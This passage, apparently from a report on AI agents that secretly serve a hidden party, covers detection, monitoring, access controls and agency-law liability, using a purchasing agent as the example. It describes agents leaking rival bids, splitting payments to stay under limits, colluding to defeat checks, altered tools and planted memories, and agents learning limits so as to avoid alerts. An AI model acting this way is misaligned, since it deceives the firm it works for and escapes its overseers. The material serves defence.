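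Nobody has a large sample of disloyal agents from which to measure how much more common a sign is among them than among loyal ones. But a firm can estimate an upper limit by measuring how common the sign is among all its agents, nearly all of which are probably loyal. If 5 per cent of them contact a new address each month, that sign can be at most about 20 times as common among disloyal agents, even if every disloyal agent shows it. A very common sign is almost useless because its upper limit is so low. In measurements that Canale and Soulis cite, 50.8 per cent of developers had at least one tool server on their computers, so finding one could at most double the odds of disloyalty.

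### When every recorded action is permitted

Some disloyal behaviour leaves no suspicious record. The pump manufacturer's agent might read every bid, open the delivery records, rank one foundry first and email the result to the head of purchasing. It has permission for each action, contacts nobody unusual and gives a reason that matches what it read. A loyal agent could produce the same records, so these records have a likelihood ratio of about 1 and barely change the probability of disloyalty.

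Counting the foundry's wins over a year helps only a little, because 18 wins in 25 close contests could mean that the agent is favouring the foundry or that it is right to value the foundry's reliability. To find out which, the manufacturer has to test the agent's choice with matched pairs, and it needs the activity records to reconstruct the information the agent had at the time.

### Responding in proportion to the evidence

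If the company suspended every agent in the example that triggered an alert, it would stop about 40 loyal agents to catch two disloyal ones. It can start with cheaper measures and go further as the evidence becomes stronger:

1. **Closer review.** An analyst reads the agent's recent sessions and looks for an innocent cause, such as a model update or new instructions. The analyst should first save the agent's memory, instructions and tool versions, because a restart or a well-meant repair could destroy evidence. If the records are thin, the firm can collect more detail about this agent for a few weeks.
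2. **Replay.** The firm runs the suspicious case again in a test environment, without the unapproved tool or the doubtful memory. If the behaviour disappears, the firm has probably found the cause. OpenAI used a similar method to test new safeguards, by replaying internal cases in which a model had taken actions it should not have.
3. **Reduced access.** The purchasing agent can go on ranking bids while a person sends its emails and approves the awards. This costs a loyal agent's users some time, but they can keep working.
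4. **Suspension.** The firm stops the agent and withdraws its keys, because a stopped agent's keys may still work for someone else.

The right step also depends on what the agent could do. A 19 per cent chance of disloyalty may justify suspending an agent that pays invoices, while one that books meeting rooms can probably keep running under review. For high-risk actions, Kausar and colleagues recommend immediate blocks or extra identity checks while the investigation continues. At the pump maker, a change to a supplier's bank details would be a good candidate for these measures.

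When a monitor pauses an agent, someone independent of the agent's user should decide whether it may resume. OpenAI describes a monitor that pauses a long session and alerts the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. This works well when the agent has made a mistake and the user wants to know. But if the user is the hidden operator, the alert warns them and they can still resume the session.

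### Whose privacy does monitoring affect?

Records of an agent's work also contain information about the people who use it. If an employee asks an assistant to improve a difficult email to a manager, or to move a meeting because of a medical appointment, a full record of prompts will include that request.

Uber removes passwords and other secrets from stored records where possible, keeps the records for 13 months and lets only security staff see them. Its legal, privacy and risk teams reviewed the system before it went into use. These limits are sensible, but removing passwords mainly protects the company, and the records would still contain the email to the manager and the medical appointment.

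False alarms make the intrusion worse. If each of the 2,000 agents worked for a different employee, investigating all 42 alerts would require reading the conversations of about 40 people whose agents had done nothing disloyal. A more accurate detector would therefore protect employees' privacy as well as save analysts' time.

A firm can monitor agents that work unattended more closely than assistants that talk with employees all day. The purchasing agent mostly exchanges messages with suppliers, so the firm has good reason to keep everything it reads and writes. For a personal assistant, the firm could routinely check only tool calls and destinations, and open the conversations after an alert, with approval from someone outside the security team. It would then miss planted instructions unless they led the assistant to do something unusual.

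The firm must also decide how long to keep the records. In the indictment over stolen virtual currency, the thefts came about 9 and 15 months after the North Korean workers were hired. A firm that kept records for only 180 days would have lost the early months of both jobs by the time of the thefts, and one that kept them for 13 months would still have lost the start of the second. Destinations and tool calls usually reveal less about an employee's private life than conversations do, so a firm could keep them for two years and delete most conversations much sooner.

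## How can access be arranged to limit and expose a disloyal agent?

A firm can limit what an agent can do without knowing whom the agent serves. If the pump manufacturer's purchasing agent cannot send email outside the company, it cannot email a rival's price to the favoured foundry, whether its disloyalty comes from a planted memory, a dishonest vendor or the model's training. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, argue that ordinary software enforces permissions on files, databases and services, so these permissions still hold when someone tricks the model or the model has the wrong aims.

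Limits on access can also make disloyalty easier to see. An agent with access to everything can copy the supplier database without breaking a rule, and the copy is one log entry among thousands. If the agent has no right to copy the database, the system blocks and logs the attempt. Loyal agents run into limits too, so a blocked attempt is a reason to look at the agent's recent work, not proof that it serves someone else.

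### Whose name is on the action?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security guidance that many firms follow. Its August 2026 post *Back to the Future* describes the shortcuts people take to get agents working quickly. Employees share their own passwords with agents, or run an agent on their laptop under their own account. Developers give agents long-lived keys, which work for anyone who holds them and often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. NIST calls sharing passwords and keys common but gives no figures.

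With any of these shortcuts, the firm loses track of who did what. If the purchasing agent logs in as the head of purchasing and sends a bid to a stranger, the log shows that the head of purchasing sent it.

*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose contributors include staff of Google, Amazon and IBM, recommends giving every agent its own identity. A register lists each agent's version, status, owner and contact details. If the firm names a person as the owner, and not just a department, investigators know whom to ask. The coalition also separates the agent's own rights from the rights it borrows. For example, the purchasing agent might always have the right to read current bids, but borrow the right to propose an award only when a buyer has started the task. The credential for the borrowed right names both the buyer and the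 agent.

South and colleagues propose doing this with three linked tokens, which are small signed files that a service can check. One identifies the user and another the agent. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and can include limits and an expiry date. If the purchasing agent passes part of its job, such as converting currencies, to another agent, this creates a delegation chain that shows who authorized what. The coalition wants rights to shrink at each step and never exceed those of the person who started the chain. If the firm cancels one link, the links below it should also stop working.

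Such records are most useful when an outsider has altered a tool or a memory, because investigators can tell the agent's actions apart from the employee's. They are weak against a hidden operator, such as the consultant who ranks bids with an agent on a private account and never registers it with the manufacturer. If the consultant logs in to the manufacturer's systems and lets an agent take over, the manufacturer sees only the consultant. Even a complete chain would name the consultant but omit the foundry's commission. North Korean workers exploited the same gap when they paid Americans to give fingerprints for them.

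The coalition also suggests tying the identity of high-risk agents to a signed record of their code and model. If someone swaps the model, the agent loses its most dangerous rights. But the signature only shows that the agent is running the model the firm approved, so it wouldn't reveal a loyalty trained into that model from the start.

A system like this takes work to run. South and colleagues mention repeated sign-ins for each service. They also mention a privacy risk, since the company that issues the tokens could track an agent from one service to the next.

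Standards for agents are still early. In February, NIST asked the public how to identify agents and limit their rights, in a draft titled *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The draft sets no rules and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, which would probably include the consultant's. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), and now plans a demonstration project. In September, it did finalize general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026).

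### Rights that last as long as the task

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its present task needs. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, includes tool misuse and the abuse of identities and privileges in its Top 10 for agentic applications. The list also uses the term "least agency", which Auth0, a company that sells login software, explains as limiting both what an agent can reach and how freely it may act without checking back.

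The purchasing agent could receive a new credential when each tender opens. The credential would let it read the bids for that tender and nothing else, and would expire when the tender closes. For borrowed rights, the coalition recommends lifetimes of seconds to minutes, so the agent has to keep renewing them.

Short-lived credentials mainly hinder an outsider who steals a key. In one campaign described in Anthropic's 2026 report, criminals used stolen keys for a month. If the keys had expired after ten minutes, they would have had to keep stealing new ones. An agent from a dishonest vendor, or one trained to be loyal to someone else, does its disloyal work during the task and keeps receiving valid credentials. Limiting what those credentials can open still helps in these cases, because an agent with access to only one tender cannot leak ten years of prices.

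Withdrawing a credential stops only new requests. It does not cancel a request that another service has already received, such as a payment order, or recall information that has reached its recipient (Zhou and Zhang, 2026, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*).

### Reading without sending

A purchasing agent that has a mailbox and access to the bids can leak them, but many firms would grant both without considering this. Zhou and Zhang note that the right to read a document need not include the right to transmit it. The manufacturer can let the agent read every bid but send email only to foundries that have registered for the tender. If the agent runs on the manufacturer's own systems, this blocks leaks to other addresses, whatever caused them. Someone has to keep the list of foundries up to date, and a new foundry may wait a day for its first reply.

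A restriction on an agent's email has to reach the system that delivers the mail. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the written policy records this correctly, but the credential that the system then issues contains only a general permission to send mail. If the agent tries to send the summary to Bob, the mail service checks the credential, finds it valid and delivers the message. Every component works correctly, but the restriction is lost between the policy and the credential.

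Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a formula:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that put it into practice. E(M(P)) is everything those controls would let the agent do, and α translates this into the policy's terms. The result must fall entirely within ⟦P⟧, the effects the policy allows. In the example, the agent could email Bob, which the policy doesn't allow, so the system fails the test even if the agent never does so. A firm can therefore look for such gaps before anything goes wrong by trying forbidden actions with the agent's credentials.

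A list of approved destinations enforced by the mail service would have stopped the Postmark imitation, which blind-copied every message. The same list inside the tool would have been useless because the attacker controlled the tool. A malicious tool could also bypass email by opening its own internet connection, so the firm has to restrict the tool's network access too. Zhou and Zhang describe AgentBound, a system that confines tool servers this way.

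### Freezing the tools

A firm can fix each tool at a version it has examined and install an update only after someone has compared it with that version. This measure targets outsiders who alter a tool. Zhou and Zhang describe one proposal, ETDI, in which the provider signs each version of a tool's definition and declares the permissions the tool needs, so a changed definition no longer matches the approved one.

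A tool can start forwarding data to an outside service without changing its name or inputs. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which list the resources a tool may read, the data it may send and who may receive it. If any of these changed, the firm would reconsider its approval. But the firm still has to trust whoever writes the contract, because a dishonest author would leave out the forwarding.

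Fixing versions delays security repairs along with other updates, so a firm needs a fast route for urgent repairs. It also doesn't prevent changes to content stored on someone else's server. The skill that downloaded a list of referral links could change its recommendations without a new version. A vendor that hosts the whole agent can also rewrite the agent's hidden instructions overnight, and the manufacturer's only protections are regular tests and a contract requiring notice of changes.

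### Following the data to the door

At the pump maker, a list of approved destinations would not stop the agent from sending a rival's price to the favoured foundry. The foundry is a bidder, so its address is on the list.

To close this gap, the system has to track where the contents of an email came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes how researchers have adapted an idea from the 1970s, in which software labels information by origin, keeps the labels attached as the information moves, and checks them before a sensitive action. A price from one foundry's bid would carry a label that allows it to be sent only to the manufacturer's staff and that foundry.

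Some designs also split the agent into two models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a planning model that calls the tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads the text but can only return values. At the pump maker, the quarantined model would read a bid and return its price, its delivery date and a quality score, so a command hidden in the bid would never reach the planning model. CaMeL and FIDES, which combine this split with labels, reportedly perform well on a standard test of prompt injection.

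The split protects less well when the quarantined model returns a biased value. A flattering bid, or a loyalty trained into that model, might still raise a quality score from six to nine. Zhou and Zhang make a similar point about a workflow in which a source can answer only yes or no when asked whether a draft may leave the company. That answer still decides whether confidential data gets out.

Labels are also hard to keep accurate. Agents routinely paraphrase, summarize and translate what they read (*Ghost in the Agent*, 2026), so a program cannot track information just by following copied text. The cautious approach is to assume that anything an agent writes may draw on everything it has read, and to label it accordingly. Under this rule, a purchasing agent that had read five bids could not email any of the bidders, because each email would carry the labels of the other four bids. Firms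 will want exceptions, but *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) treats the question of when it is safe to relax a label as unsolved.

The manufacturer could avoid much of this difficulty by using a separate session for each foundry. Each session would have access only to the bid of the foundry it writes to, so it would have no rival's price to leak. The manufacturer would lose some bargaining power, since the agent could no longer tell a foundry that another had offered a lower price.

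A small leak would remain, because the session that ranks the bids might have the session that writes the emails ask one foundry to "look at its price again", which tells the foundry that its bid is not the lowest. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that most systems for controlling information allow a leak of at least one bit (a single yes or no) per run. In a sealed tender that bit could be worth a lot of money, so a person should read any message about price before it goes out.

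### Dividing the job

Accountants have long had different employees choose suppliers and pay them. This separation of duties works for agents too. The purchasing agent would rank the bids, a buyer would approve the award, and a different agent with its own identity would handle the invoices. An agent that favours the foundry could then influence who wins, but could not change the foundry's bank details or pay it for castings that never arrived.

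The Coalition for Secure AI gives the example of an invoice agent that can read invoices and purchase orders and start small payments itself. A sample rule allows a payment only if the request comes from an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and the risk score is below 70. Larger payments need a person's approval.

An agent could easily get around a limit on single payments by splitting a bill for 23,000 into five payments of 4,600. Zhou and Zhang describe the same problem with two agents that may each buy one item for a task that needs only one, so together they buy two without either exceeding its own limit. The remedy is to set a shared total and make each agent reserve its share before it acts. The system must check the total and reserve the money in one step, so that two agents cannot claim the same money. *Provable Authority* (2026)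 proposes adding such totals to the record that already governs what human employees may sign for, and issuing a credential that works for only one transaction.

Agents can also defeat the division by cooperating. The coalition warns that two agents may pass data or requests to each other and together do what neither could do alone. If the ranking agent can send the invoice agent free text, it can send a persuasive reason to pay. It is safer to let the invoice agent see the signed order and the delivery note but nothing the ranking agent wrote.

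### Why two agents may amount to one check

If two agents run on the same model, having one check the other's ranking of foundries does little against disloyalty, because a loyalty trained into the model is present in both. The checking agent will tend to find the ranking reasonable if the favoured foundry is first. The check still catches random slips, such as a misread date.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that any one developer's model secretly favours the foundry. The chance that two agents on the same model both favour it is still 1 in 1,000. If the agents run on models from unrelated developers, the chance falls to 1 in 1,000,000, provided that nobody has influenced both developers.

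Different models from the same vendor are not independent either. A vendor that earns a referral fee from the foundry can put the same hidden instruction into both the ranking agent and the checking agent. Two vendors may also rely on the same model. While Moonshot was passing Kimi customers' requests to Claude, a firm that used Kimi to check Claude's work might have been sending that work back to Claude.

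Two unrelated agents can still rely on the same sources. If both search the web and find the same three fake reviews, both may recommend the foundry. Some models resist planted pages much better than others, so a different model has some chance of rejecting the fakes. The manufacturer could make the check more reliable by giving the checking agent only the bids and the manufacturer's own delivery records.

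Using a second supplier means paying for two products and deciding between them when their choices differ. If two loyal agents choose different winners in 15 per cent of 400 tenders a year, a buyer has 60 extra cases to decide. A fixed formula is often a cheaper check. The manufacturer could score price and delivery in a spreadsheet and ask for an explanation whenever the agent's winner is not among the top two. A formula has no memory that someone could tamper with, but it does not account for a foundry's reputation.

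### The purchasing agent before and after

Suppose the purchasing agent starts with a general mailbox, the full supplier database, automatic tool updates and a login to the finance system. The manufacturer then introduces the measures described above.

| What a disloyal agent might attempt | With broad access | With narrow access | Trace with narrow access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the supplier database to an unknown address | Succeeds | Fails, because the agent can open only the current tender and the mail system rejects the address | Refused requests under the agent's own name |
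| Tell the foundry a rival's price | Succeeds | Mostly fails, because the session that writes to the foundry cannot open rival bids | A refused request, or a hint in an email that a person reads |
| Copy all mail through an altered tool | Succeeds after the next update | Fails unless the reviewer misses the change | The new line of code, or a rejected recipient |
| Change the foundry's bank details | Succeeds | Fails, because the agent cannot reach the finance system | A refused login |
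| Award the contract to the foundry | Succeeds | Needs a buyer's approval | The recommendation, with the buyer's name |
| Rank the foundry first in a close contest | Succeeds | Succeeds | Nothing unusual |

With narrow access, most of the first five attempts produce a refusal, which is rarer and easier to investigate than the ordinary-looking records they would leave with broad access. A cautious agent, or the person directing it, may learn where the limits are and stop trying, which leaves the firm protected but without refusals to alert it.

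### Three objections

**Narrow access makes agents less useful.** Firms buy agents partly because they can work out how to reach a goal on their own, and nobody can list in advance every file they will need. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege in this case and leave the question open. South and colleagues add that detailed rules become long, differ from system to system and need constant updating.

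Zhou and Zhang reply that the access a task needs depends on the plan. An agent might compare bids on the firm's own computers, or send them to an outside analysis service. If both plans do the job well enough, the agent should choose one that stays within the permissions it already has. In their notation, the plan π should satisfy A(π) ⊆ G, where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires and G is the set the firm has granted. If no adequate plan stays within G, the agent can ask for a specific extension. Zhou and Zhang also suggest giving an agent limited rights to explore before it commits to a plan. This recovers some of the lost usefulness, but the agent will still sometimes have to stop and wait for an answer outside working hours.

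**People approve requests without reading them.** An agent that keeps asking for permission trains its user to do this. NIST compares it to attacks in which criminals send someone login prompts until the person taps "approve" to make them stop. The Model Context Protocol also lets a tool server ask the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that this channel could be used to obtain passwords, although the protocol's rules caution against it.

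An agent should ask for approval less often and about larger decisions. A buyer who has to approve 40 emails a day will soon approve them without thinking. The same buyer could probably give proper attention to three or four contract awards a week, with the runner-up's bid shown alongside the winner's. Zhou and Zhang recommend letting one approval cover every step within its scope, and asking again only when the agent needs to go beyond that scope.

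**The most valuable disloyal act needs no forbidden access.** The act the foundry would pay for is in the last row of the table, and no restriction on email or payments would prevent it. Here the manufacturer can only limit what the agent knows, by always replacing the foundries' names with codes before the agent ranks the bids. The agent then usually can't tell which bid to favor, whether its preference for the foundry comes from a planted memory, a vendor's hidden instruction or training.

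Codes would not stop the consultant, who can ask the foundry what price it bid and look for that number. The manufacturer cannot control an agent on the consultant's private account, so it would have to require the consultant to work inside the manufacturer's systems, with an agent that the manufacturer has registered and whose instructions it can read.

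## Who is answerable when the insider is software?

A consultant who works inside a manufacturer's systems can take a secret commission from a foundry. If the manufacturer finds out, it will want its money back. When the consultant is an AI agent, the manufacturer has to claim the money from a person or a company, because software owns nothing.

In the United States, England and other common-law countries, agency law governs people who act on behalf of others. American lawyers usually start with the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of judge-made law published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private association of judges, lawyers and professors. It is not a statute, but courts rely on it heavily. DeMott, the law professor who led its drafting, notes in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that the law on these questions varies little from state to state.

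### A hidden principal can be lawful

Under section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when two people agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. The principal is undisclosed if the other party to a deal does not know that the agent is acting for anyone. Open Casebook's *Undisclosed Principal* (2025) explains that the principal is unidentified if the other party knows that there is a principal but not who it is.

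Suppose the pump manufacturer wants the plot next to its factory and expects the owner to raise the price for an eager buyer. It can send an agent to buy the plot in the agent's own name. Barnes Walker's *Undisclosed Principal Agency Law*, a Florida law firm's glossary entry, describes this as common in property deals. The agent may decline to identify the buyer but must not misrepresent who it is.

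The seller has some protection because the contract binds the hidden principal even though the seller did not know of one. Rasmusen (2004) offers an economic justification for this rule. The agent is normally liable on the contract too. Under section 2.06, the hidden principal also cannot rely on private limits to the agent's authority that the seller had no reason to expect.

The purchasing agent's case is different because the manufacturer, which the agent is supposed to represent, doesn't know about the hidden party. For a human agent, that is a question of loyalty.

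### What loyalty requires of a human agent

Section 8.01 requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with their relationship. The sections that follow define this duty more specifically.

| Section | What an agent must not do | How the consultant might breach it |
|---|---|---|
| 8.02 | Take a material benefit from a third party through the agent's position | Accepting the foundry's commission |
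| 8.03 | Deal with the principal as, or for, an adverse party | Negotiating the price of castings for both sides |
| 8.04 | Compete with the principal or help its competitors | Helping a rival pump maker while still engaged |
| 8.05 | Use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else | Telling the foundry the most the manufacturer would pay |

Section 8.06 allows all of this if the principal consents. An agent may serve both sides of a sale, but must tell each about the other and disclose every fact that would reasonably affect their judgement. The consent must concern a specific transaction, or a type that could be expected in the ordinary course of the work. A line in a consultant's standard terms that "partners may compensate us" would probably not be enough. Nor, according to DeMott, would an industry custom the principal has never heard of.

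An agent who takes a bribe is liable even if the principal cannot show any harm, and even if the agent believed there would be none. DeMott cites a 2009 New York case, *Samba Enterprises v. iMesh*, in which a client hired a firm to find it a business partner, and the firm had secretly agreed to take a fee from the partner it recommended. Under this rule, the pump manufacturer does not have to prove harm, which would be the hardest part of its case, and the consultant cannot escape liability by arguing that the foundry really was the best choice.

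### When does a firm know what its agent knows?

Courts often treat a principal as knowing any fact its agent knows that matters to the agent's work. DeMott's *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (2003) gives the example of an art collector, Isabella, whose agent Bernard buys land for her museum. Bernard learns that a third person has an unrecorded claim on the land and says nothing, because he would lose his commission if Isabella withdrew. The law treats Isabella as having known, so she takes the land subject to the claim.

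If the seller had bribed Bernard to keep quiet, Isabella would not be charged with his knowledge, under the adverse-interest exception. The exception is narrow. *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* (Loewenstein, 2013) describes it as covering conduct "entirely adverse to the principal", so mixed motives do not suffice. The Ninth Circuit's *4.13 Adverse Interest Exception*, a model jury instruction used in the western United States, similarly requires that the agent acted solely for their own purposes or a third party's. A principal can still be liable to an outsider who dealt with the agent in good faith, or if the principal knowingly kept a benefit from the agent's actions.

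So if the foundry paid the consultant to conceal that its castings crack, the foundry could not defend itself by saying that the manufacturer knew. But if the consultant, speaking for the manufacturer, vouched for the castings and a customer then bought pumps, the customer could probably treat the manufacturer as knowing what the consultant knew.

It is not yet clear how this applies to an AI agent that has read the crack report. A court might look at what the manufacturer had in its files rather than ask what the software knew. Keeping detailed activity records would then carry a legal risk as well as a benefit, because a firm that had stored a clear warning for a year would find it hard to claim it didn't know.

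### Why these duties do not bind software

Legal agency requires two persons who can hold rights and owe obligations, and a program can do neither. DeMott writes in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, an essay from about the time of the Restatement, that an "electronic agent" is legally an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on electronic contracts, treats such programs the same way. A program also cannot agree to work under someone's control, as a human agent does.

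Some scholars disagree. In an early version of *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the law professor Noam Kolt quotes the Restatement's comment that a program can be neither principal nor agent, then lists writers who think the law should treat a computer like a human agent if people use it like one. Kolt suggests a possible compromise, in which the case for applying agency law becomes stronger as the software becomes more autonomous. In the journal version (2026), he warns that the usual remedies for disloyalty, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed. Unlike a disloyal broker, an AI agent has no licence or fee to lose.

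Treating the agent as an instrument can leave a firm with more responsibility than it would have for an employee. Under section 7.07, an employer is not vicariously liable for an employee's "frolic", an independent course of conduct that is not meant to serve the employer. DeMott argues that a malfunctioning program is not on a frolic, even if it fails in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected. If a human buyer sells a bidder's drawings to the foundry, the manufacturer can argue that the buyer acted alone, but it would have more difficulty arguing this about its AI purchasing agent.

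That essay predates language models by many years, and DeMott was thinking of programs that operated within fixed constraints. A court might well distinguish a malfunction from deliberate tampering by an outsider.

### What courts have held so far

Decisions on AI systems have mostly gone against the firms that deployed them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a passenger relied on the airline's chatbot, which wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. A British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation (Barry Sookman, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). It called the chatbot "just a part of Air Canada's website" (quoted in GZERO Media, *Keeping your promises*) and awarded about C$650 in damages. Business Law Today notes that the ruling has limited authority because it is not a court decision.

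On June 9, 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, that had linked two publishers to scams although none of the cited sources did. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Google argued users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

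*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. This is a regulator's position, not a ruling, and in June PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) still described the question of liability to consumers as "wide open."

Both decided cases concern false statements to outsiders. The firm responsible was easy to identify, and neither case involved a hidden beneficiary. The cases suggest that the pump manufacturer could not blame its agent if a customer or bidder complained, but they do not help it recover money from whoever corrupted the agent.

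An email from the purchasing agent can commit the manufacturer to an order under the doctrine of apparent authority if the foundry reasonably believes that the agent has the power to place orders and the manufacturer has done something to create that belief. DeMott describes a case in which a man with a company's email address bought scrap railcars with a cheque for over $115,000 that bounced. The court held that the address alone did not give him apparent authority to bind the company. A manufacturer that has let its agent send award notices for a year has done much more to create the belief than one that only provides an email address. But a foundry that had secretly arranged its own win could hardly claim to have believed that the manufacturer wanted this.

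### What the IT-worker cases show about liability

The North Korean cases show who is held responsible when the insider is out of reach. US prosecutors have mostly convicted facilitators and have treated the employers as victims.

An employer may still have broken the law by paying wages, because US sanctions prohibit most payments to people affiliated with North Korea. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Welling, Shaheen and colleagues, 2026) explains that liability is strict, so the Treasury's sanctions office can penalize a company that did not know whom it was paying. On March 12, 2026, the office sanctioned two entities and six individuals over schemes that it said had earned nearly $800 million in 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers*. Crowell & Moring's *From Deepfakes to Sanctions Violations* notes that a company may also face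 claims over export controls, securities law and data privacy.

When an employer discovers a fraudulent worker, state law may require it to pay final wages quickly, but sanctions law forbids the payment if the worker is North Korean. Welling and colleagues advise employers to consult a lawyer before paying anything, and to consider blocking the money or holding it in escrow. They also warn that the worker may invoke wage laws or present an extortion demand as a request for severance pay.

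The same strict rule would presumably apply to fees for an AI agent. If the consultant passed part of the manufacturer's payments to a sanctioned organization, it would not matter that software had done the ranking. A poisoned memory creates less exposure of this kind because the manufacturer pays the outsider nothing directly. However, the manufacturer's orders may still go to a sanctioned supplier.

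### The purchasing agent's four routes

The manufacturer would sue a different defendant for each of the four ways the purchasing agent could come to favour the foundry. The table lists the manufacturer's likely claims under general common-law principles, though the details would vary by country and contract.

| Route | Who may be liable to the manufacturer | What it must prove | What it will probably lack |
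|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden operator | The consultant, and perhaps the foundry | A secret benefit connected with the work | Bank records and the instructions on the consultant's account |
| Altered tool or memory | Whoever altered it | Who made the change, and what it cost | A real name behind the account |
| Steering by the vendor | The vendor | A hidden fee or instruction, and a duty or promise that it broke | The vendor's instructions, ranking code and fee agreements |
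| Trained-in loyalty | Whoever trained it in, and perhaps the developer | The preference, the intent behind it and the loss | Training data and internal messages |

The manufacturer has its best claim against the consultant. Suppose the foundry bid $412,000, the runner-up bid $400,000, and the foundry paid the consultant $8,000. If the consultant was legally the manufacturer's agent, the manufacturer can usually recover the $8,000 without showing that the ranking was wrong. To recover the $12,000 difference in price, it would have to show that an honest ranking would have put the runner-up first. A matched-pair test could help show this if the consultant's AI agent were still available in its original state.

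The consultant might reply that they only gave advice and never represented anyone. A court would look at how the relationship worked, not just its label, so emails that the consultant's AI agent sent to bidders in the manufacturer's name would be useful evidence. The consultant also cannot shift the duty of loyalty to the software. A human subcontractor would owe the manufacturer that duty too, but an AI agent does not, so the consultant must answer for the work.

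If an outsider altered a tool, the manufacturer may have a good claim but nobody to sue. The developer of the false Postmark tool, for example, went by a username. Meanwhile, a rival foundry whose confidential price had leaked could sue the manufacturer for breaking a promise to protect that price. The companies behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons are easier to identify, but they could say that an employee clicked the button and that the text was only marketing. The manufacturer would have to link the planted memory to a particular order.

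Whether a vendor owes its customers loyalty depends on what it sells. A company that licenses ready-made software is usually an ordinary seller and owes them none. One that runs a purchasing service, negotiates with foundries for the manufacturer and takes the manufacturer's instructions looks more like an agent. DeMott notes that a clause disclaiming loyalty has no effect if the rest of the agreement creates an agency. However, the parties can agree that some matters fall outside the agency. Auction houses do this when they reserve the right to cancel a sale against the seller's wishes. A vendor could similarly try to reserve the right to promote "preferred suppliers". Without an agency relationship, the manufacturer would have to base any claim on the contract or on a false statement, such as a brochure's promise of neutral rankings.

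A loyalty trained into the model is the hardest kind to litigate. The manufacturer probably has no contract with the model's developer and, as with Grok 4, intent would be hard to prove. If one of the developer's employees secretly inserted the loyalty for the foundry's owner, section 7.07 could also protect the developer, because the employee was not trying to serve the developer. The manufacturer might then argue that the developer was careless in supervising its staff or securing its training data. DeMott describes this kind of claim against brokerage firms whose employees defrauded outsiders. The manufacturer would need evidence from inside the developer, which it could get only through a lawsuit or a regulator.

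### Would a duty of loyalty for AI companies help?

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) finds that computer scientists' theories of agents lack the legal duties of loyalty and rules on conflicts of interest. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) adds that computer science has also neglected the third parties with whom an agent deals. The first paper proposes using agency law as a list of harms to avoid when designing agents, instead of applying the law to them directly.

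*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes that companies that design or deploy conversational AI systems should have a fiduciary duty to their users, as a lawyer has to a client. They would have to act in users' interests, protect their information, and disclose any conflict of interest, remove it or decline to answer. For instance, a service that received money from payday lenders would have to say so before it advised anyone on a small-business loan. Disclosure would be required if a reasonable person would consider the system compromised by its owners, its income or its political incentives.

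Erickson answers the objection that nobody expects loyalty from a tool by saying that the duty would fall on the companies, and that these systems present themselves as trusted advisers. This reasoning fits a chatbot that discusses someone's health better than a purchasing agent that emails foundries. For business agents, a stronger reason is that the firm has delegated a decision and cannot see how the agent makes it. An Illinois court used similar reasoning in *Martin v. Heinold Commodities*, holding that a commodities broker had to explain its complex fees to prospective clients because they had no other way to learn about them.

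Disclosure may change less than its supporters hope. In experiments that Daylian Cain and colleagues published in 2005, advisers helped people estimate the value of coins in a jar, and some earned more if the estimates were too high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Software may not exaggerate more after disclosure, but human buyers would still have to decide how much to discount a ranking, and people soon stop noticing a notice that appears on every screen. AI buyers may instead discount too much, like the shopping agents that penalized "Sponsored" labels.

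A company cannot disclose an influence it does not know about. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a retailer that hires a specialist to fill the web with content meant to make AI systems recommend its office chairs. The AI company receives no money and may be unaware of the campaign. Wen and colleagues therefore want both disclosure and outside audits of commercial influence on AI answers.

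A duty to disclose would help the pump manufacturer even if the notices changed nobody's behaviour. At present, the manufacturer may have to prove that a vendor's hidden fee distorted a ranking. If the law required vendors to disclose such fees, it would only have to prove that the fee existed and that the vendor concealed it. The rule would not help against a planted memory or a secret loyalty, because the people responsible have already decided to deceive.

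### Must a firm keep logs?

The EU's AI Act sets some of the most detailed duties for firms that use AI, but they apply mainly to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 26, a firm that uses such a system must monitor how it works, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also inform affected workers before using the system in the workplace.

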